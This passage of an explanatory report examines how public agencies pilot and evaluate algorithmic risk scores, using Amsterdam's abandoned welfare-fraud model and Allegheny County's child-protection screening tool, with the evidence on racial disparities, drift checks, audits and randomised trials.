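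The end-of-pilot check deals with the problem Amsterdam faced. A group with few members may never produce a significant result, even if the model treats it badly, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of fairness. Suppose the pilot finds that the model's rate of needless investigations for a group is 0.2 percentage points higher than the staff's. With 1,140 applications on each side, the margin of error is about 1.6 points, so the true difference is probably below the 2-point limit and the model passes. With 400 on each side, the margin is about 2.7 points, and the office can't tell whether the difference is below the limit. It can then extend the pilot or abandon it, but it should not adopt the model. Two points is a loose limit when the staff's rate is 4%, but a tighter one would require many more cases.

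Comparing the model with staff in the same group also avoids expecting perfection only from the model. If the pilot shows that staff are more biased than the model, stopping the model would leave that bias in place, so the plan should also include a response to that result.

### Checking for drift

A model can get worse without anyone changing it, because the cases change. The benefit rules may be different from those in force when the training data was collected, or a new form may leave a field blank that people used to fill in. Statisticians call such changes drift. A simple index compares the share of cases in each band of scores now (a) with the share in testing (e), and adds up the results for all the bands:

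PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose 70% of test cases had low scores, 20% medium and 10% high, and this month the shares are 55%, 25% and 20%. The index is about 0.12. Lenders often use this index, and they commonly treat 0.1 as a reason to look more closely and 0.25 as a major change.

The office should calculate the index for each group and for important inputs, as well as for the scores. It should also run the check before the pilot, comparing training cases with current applications. In Amsterdam, that comparison would have shown that over half of the training cases merited suspicion, while caseworkers flagged 7% of applications.

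A low index doesn't show that the model is accurate. The link between applicants' circumstances and the right decision could change while the mix of scores stays the same, and only the random reviews would reveal it.

### Who can stop it

One named person should have the authority to stop the pilot the same day, without waiting for a committee or the supplier. That person should not be the project's manager, who would be judging their own work. A deputy should have the same authority when that person is on holiday. If a result crosses a limit, the pilot should stop by default, and anyone who wants to continue it should have to give written reasons.

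The office also has to be able to do the work without the model. If it has kept enough caseworkers in the comparison group, they can take on the remaining applications. Someone who can't see the model's score should rescreen any application that the model has flagged but nobody has investigated. If investigators have already contacted someone because of a faulty flag, the office should tell that person what happened and correct any decision that resulted from the flag.

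### What people concluded from Amsterdam

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Given the sample sizes above, that seems a reasonable length, but only if caseworkers had kept screening some of the applications. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, thought it had perhaps been a mistake to start with one of the most complicated systems. He ruled out using AI to assess welfare applicants again.

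Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a choice, because it returned applicants to a process the city itself had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

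The critics objected to the project itself as well as the pilot's design. In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, which included people on benefits, had called for an end to the project. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its objections led the city to drop some inputs, including age. De Zwart doubted that a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do, and suggested looking instead for people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it.

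The 3% figure is a weaker argument against the model than it looks, because caseworkers already screen every application for the same rare problem. De Zwart's objection is harder to answer with data, because a pilot can measure how often a model is wrong but not whether a city should score its residents. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that the council first heard about the project in the month the pilot was due to start. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and IJmker asked whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. Elected representatives should settle such questions before staff spend years building a model.

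Outside experts mostly fall between these positions. El Aazani and colleagues would allow risk profiling of people on welfare under strict conditions, and would be more lenient if the checks were meant to help people correct mistakes. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, written for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) argues that measurements and technical fixes are never enough to detect and prevent discrimination. The risk also depends on what happens to people who are flagged and whether they can get a wrong decision corrected in time, and reweighting changed neither in Amsterdam.

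The city has since planned a test of its human process. Gemeente Amsterdam's draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, proposes adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias affects whom staff investigate.

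## One case from start to finish: child-protection calls

Amsterdam gave up its model within months, but Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used one since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. It is the most studied child-protection model, so it is a good case for working through the steps in order.

### How the score reaches a screener

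When a caller to the county's hotline alleges abuse, state law requires an investigation. The other calls, about 85% of the total, are mostly about neglect. For these, a screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor approves or changes the recommendation. Before 2016, screeners could look up a family's past foster care, arrests and other history in the county's linked records. The county gave them little guidance on using this information and couldn't tell whether they had read it. Screeners almost never learned how their decisions turned out.

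The Allegheny Family Screening Tool turns those records into a score from 1 to 20. It predicts whether a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). Race is not an input. The tool scores every child in the household, but the screener sees only the highest score.

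If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, a high-risk notice replaces the number and investigation becomes the default. Staff then need a supervisor's explicit approval to close the call. A low-risk notice recommends closing it, but staff can investigate without approval. Investigators don't see the score, so it can affect removals only by changing which families they visit.

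The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county later dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a review by the county's human services department.

### What screeners did without it

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 calls from January 2010 to September 2019. About half involved a Black child, although only 13.5% of the county's population is Black. Before the tool, screeners investigated calls about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than calls about white children.

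To estimate how much of this gap was unwarranted disparity, the researchers compared children with the same potential for maltreatment, measured by whether they would enter foster care within six months if left at home. The gap was still 8.8 to 10.5 points. The estimate is a range because the county did not appear to assign calls to screeners at random. By this measure, differences in danger explain little of the raw gap.

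Several of the 29 screeners with enough calls to compare had especially large gaps. That was a reason to supervise those screeners more closely, whether or not the county adopted a model.

### Two findings that seem to disagree

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines what would have happened if the county had used the score alone to decide which children to investigate. It assumes that the county would have investigated every child who scored 15 or more, which the tool then labelled high risk. County staff later pointed out errors in the data, including faulty identification numbers. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis on corrected records.

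| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The score alone would have produced a racial gap more than twice as large as the one screeners produced with its help. Yet Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, or 31%, and the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or 48%.

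Both findings can be true because they come from different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared the model alone with screeners who had it (the last two rows of the table). Rittenhouse and colleagues used their own data to compare screeners with and without the model, the same kind of comparison as in the first two rows.

An unequal score could still make people's decisions more equal. Suppose an office receives 100 calls about Black children, 60 of them high-scoring, and 100 about white children, 40 of them high-scoring. Without the model, staff investigate 60% of the high-scoring calls about Black children and 50% of those about white children. For low-scoring calls, the rates are 40% for Black children and 30% for white children. The office then makes investigation the default for high-scoring calls, which raises the rate for high-scoring calls about white children to 60% and changes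 nothing else.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the model | 36 + 16 = 52 | 20 + 18 = 38 | 14 |
| Staff with the model | 36 + 16 = 52 | 24 + 18 = 42 | 10 |
| Model alone, investigating every high score | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The default closes the gap between children with the same high score. Full automation also closes that gap, but it makes the result depend entirely on who has a high score, and more Black children do.

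Something like this probably happened in Allegheny. The gap in investigations fell most among calls scoring 18 to 20, by 6.0 points, or about 65%. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that opposes these models, objects that drawing more white families into the system is no success. The objection has some merit at the highest scores, where investigations that did not lead to foster care became more common for both groups. It is weaker for the county as a whole, because the corrected figures show almost no change in how often screeners investigated either group.

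The comparison with the score alone also makes the model look somewhat worse than it should, because following the score would have meant investigating 58% of all children, while screeners investigated about 47% of the Black and white children. A stricter cut-off would still have left a racial gap. The scores that triggered the default covered only 26% of children, but they included 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. These are all raw gaps, so part of the model's gap could reflect real differences in danger.

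Correcting the data reversed another result. In the first analysis, the score alone was correct for 51.0% of children, and screeners using the tool were correct for 46.5%. After the correction, the score was correct for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. An office that commissions such a comparison should ask for results under several reasonable ways of handling duplicate records and excluded calls.

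### How large the improvement was

Three estimates suggest that the tool narrowed the investigation gap, but they differ on how much. The corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues imply a fall of only 0.7 points. A 2019 evaluation put the fall at about two points, from 9 to 7, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated a fall of 3.3 points, but they counted calls instead of children and covered more years.

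The overall gap in investigations fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again, but the reduction among the highest-scoring calls lasted. The county's summary, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, gives an 83% reduction for the highest-risk calls, compared with 65% in the published paper.

The 48% estimate for removals is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Rittenhouse and colleagues obtained it by using abuse calls, which the county always investigates, to account for other changes over time. A simpler comparison of neglect calls before and after the tool was introduced gives a similar fall of 1.9 points with much less statistical uncertainty, but it can't separate the tool's effect from that of other reforms made at the same time.

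Mistakes became less common for both groups, if removal is a good guide to which calls needed investigation.

| Per 1,000 calls | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child entered foster care within six months | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Investigated, but no child entered foster care within six months | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, but staff confirmed no allegation | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

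The tool could not affect abuse calls, and needless investigations did not fall among them, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the last two rows. The first row can't be checked this way because the county investigates every abuse call. Much of the unwarranted disparity, between 6.2 and 7.2 points, remained after the tool was introduced.

Two of the paper's three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data consultancy, all of which they disclose. Other researchers can ask the county for the data, and an independent replication would be valuable.

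### When the scores were wrong

From August 2016 to December 2017, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score by miscalculating inputs about their past contact with child protection. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to see whether screeners would follow a wrong score.

Screeners were more likely to investigate when the score on the screen was too low, and they seem to have chosen well. Investigators offered services in more than half of the investigated calls that showed a score between 11 and 15 but should have shown a higher one. Across all investigated calls in the period with the tool, they offered services in 21%, and another 23% were linked to a case that was already open.

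*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains in its summary of the study that the screeners could still see the correct history in the county's records. They had also just spoken to the caller. Many officials lack these advantages. The fault also affected only a small fraction of calls, and most wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the episode doesn't show how staff would cope with a large failure. Although screeners handled many of the affected calls sensibly, the fault lasted well over a year.

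Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors, who thought the tool scored families with long official records too high. One said that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with a family's situation today. Such doubts may explain why staff didn't simply defer to the tool. Supervisors closed the calls of 21% of the children for whom it had made investigation the default.

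Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, found similar habits in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers ignored middling scores and noticed very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. These caseworkers are unlikely to follow a faulty score blindly, but they may also dismiss a correct one.

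### What outsiders found in the model

The American Civil Liberties Union obtained the model's weights and the records of past calls from the county, far more access than most outsiders get. Its audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, covers a version the county was using in 2021.

Showing only the household's highest score widened the racial gap. When the auditors scored children individually, those from Black and non-Black families were spread similarly across most score levels. Under the household rule, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Larger families did not explain the difference, because Black households also had higher scores than other households of the same size.

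In the audit's example, a family's three children score 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the youngest, who scored 5, but the oldest child's 18 makes investigation the default. The county assesses every child in a household, so there is some reason to use the highest score. But the developers had mostly reported the model's accuracy for individual children, while screeners used a single score for the whole family.

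The auditors also retrained the model without a group of inputs that recorded whether a household member had ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for various public benefits. A juvenile probation record appeared in 27% of Black households and 9% of others. Removing these inputs lowered the model's accuracy at ranking children by risk only from 73.9% to 73.7%, on the measure described earlier for bail tools.

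That is a good argument for leaving those inputs out, but doing so would not make the scores equal. In calls that listed at least five people, leaving them out narrowed the racial gap in recommended investigations only from 17.4 to 15.6 points. The stronger objection may be that a parent can never erase an "ever" record. Many families don't know the tool exists, and those who do have no clear way to challenge a score.

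The audit examined the model's output, so it can't show whether families fared better or worse than they would have with screeners working without the model. An office can still use it to see which design choices to question before accepting a supplier's accuracy figures.

### What the randomised trials add

*Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills, tested a similar model in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The experiment covered 4,681 children in 2,832 calls. A computer randomly assigned each family to a group whose scores staff could see or a group whose scores were hidden, and the family stayed in that group if someone reported it again. Small teams discussed and decided each call. There was no default decision. The score reflected only the family's history, so staff had to weigh the new allegation themselves.

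The trial's main advantage is that it measured harm with hospital records, which the child-protection agency doesn't create. Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 29%. The new estimate just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068), but a broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment met it (p = 0.046).

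Staff achieved this by choosing different families to investigate at each level of risk. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and children with high scores were not noticeably more likely to be among them. When staff had seen the score, children whose calls they closed went on to suffer less harm. The discussion notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. One explanation is that the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history and left more time for the current allegation.

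The trial's evidence on race is much weaker. Only 3.6% of the children, or 170, were Black, and some comparisons rest on groups as small as 23. The tool seems to have reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Earlier drafts also reported a highly significant reduction in health gaps between groups, but that result came from a software error. The corrected estimates still suggest a reduction, but it could be due to chance.

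The county never let the model decide alone, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if it had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the model, children would have been no better off than when staff used it as advice, and investigations would have been less equal.

The trial also raises doubts about whether a default is necessary. Among children who scored 20 but whose calls staff closed, later harm was much higher than average in the group without the tool, but close to average in the group with it. Forcing staff to investigate every such call would therefore probably have added little. In Allegheny, by contrast, most of the reduction in racial gaps came from calls whose scores triggered the default. Kentucky's bail default, however, widened racial gaps.

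Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied a later stage, in which supervisors decide which cases need closer attention. Their trial in Northampton County covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, with little change for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Children may have been safer, but part of the fall may have come from placing more of them in foster care, away from the homes that had prompted the reports. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

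Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) ran another trial at a different agency and found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. According to *Better Together?*, the trial was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes, partly because of the pandemic. It also randomized whether staff saw the score each time someone reported a family, so many families moved between the two groups, which made long-term effects harder to measure.

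### What a screening office could conclude

An office like these has good reason to try a score as advice but little reason to let it decide alone. The best evidence that such advice protects children comes from Colorado, and the best evidence that it narrows racial gaps comes from Allegheny. Neither result is certain to hold elsewhere. An office whose screeners already treat groups alike has less to gain, and an office where a single rushed clerk handles each call lacks the team discussions that may have helped in Colorado.

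The office could begin without a default and check what happens to high-scoring children when staff close their calls. If many of them come to harm, it can make investigation the default at the top scores and count how many more families it investigates needlessly. Screeners should always be able to see the records behind a score, because those records are how screeners in Allegheny could recognise faulty scores. The office should also compare the household's highest score with the score of the child the call is about, and ask the supplier to drop inputs that add almost nothing to accuracy.

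Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large agency. The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over its first two years and about $15,000 a year after that. These figures leave out the burden on families, who can be frightened by an investigation even when it finds nothing. Nobody can appeal before the investigator arrives, so the office has to look for needless investigations itself.

### Removal is a human decision too

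Almost everything known about how accurately calls are screened in Allegheny relies on whether the child was later removed from home, a step that investigators recommend and courts order. If investigators and courts remove Black children more readily than white children in the same danger, the model learns that bias, and any study that uses removal to judge which calls needed investigating repeats it.

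Suppose 50 of every 1,000 calls about each group involve a child in serious danger, and courts remove all 50 of the Black children but only 35 of the white children. Measured by removals, the risk would be 5% for Black children and 3.5% for white children. A model that predicted removal perfectly would rate Black children as being at higher risk, and researchers would wrongly treat part of the gap in investigations as justified.

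Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. Screeners accounted for at most 19% of that disparity, so most of it arose at other stages.

Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the tool probably did not change how often investigators and courts make mistakes, so their before-and-after comparison would still hold. That is reasonable, because investigators never see the score. Even so, the unwarranted disparity could be larger than they estimate. Removal also remains an unfair test of whether the model or the screeners judge danger better, because the model was trained to predict removal and the screeners had a different goal.

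A child's risk of removal also doesn't show whether an investigation would help. Some children with a score of 20 have already had several investigations, and another may achieve nothing, while a first visit to a family with a low score might prevent an injury. Researchers are now studying children close to Allegheny's default line to find out how an investigation affects them.

Hospital records avoid some of these problems, although they miss most neglect and depend on whether a family seeks care. The Colorado trial had those records but included very few Black children. The Allegheny study covered tens of thousands of calls about Black children but had no measure of harm from outside the child-protection system.
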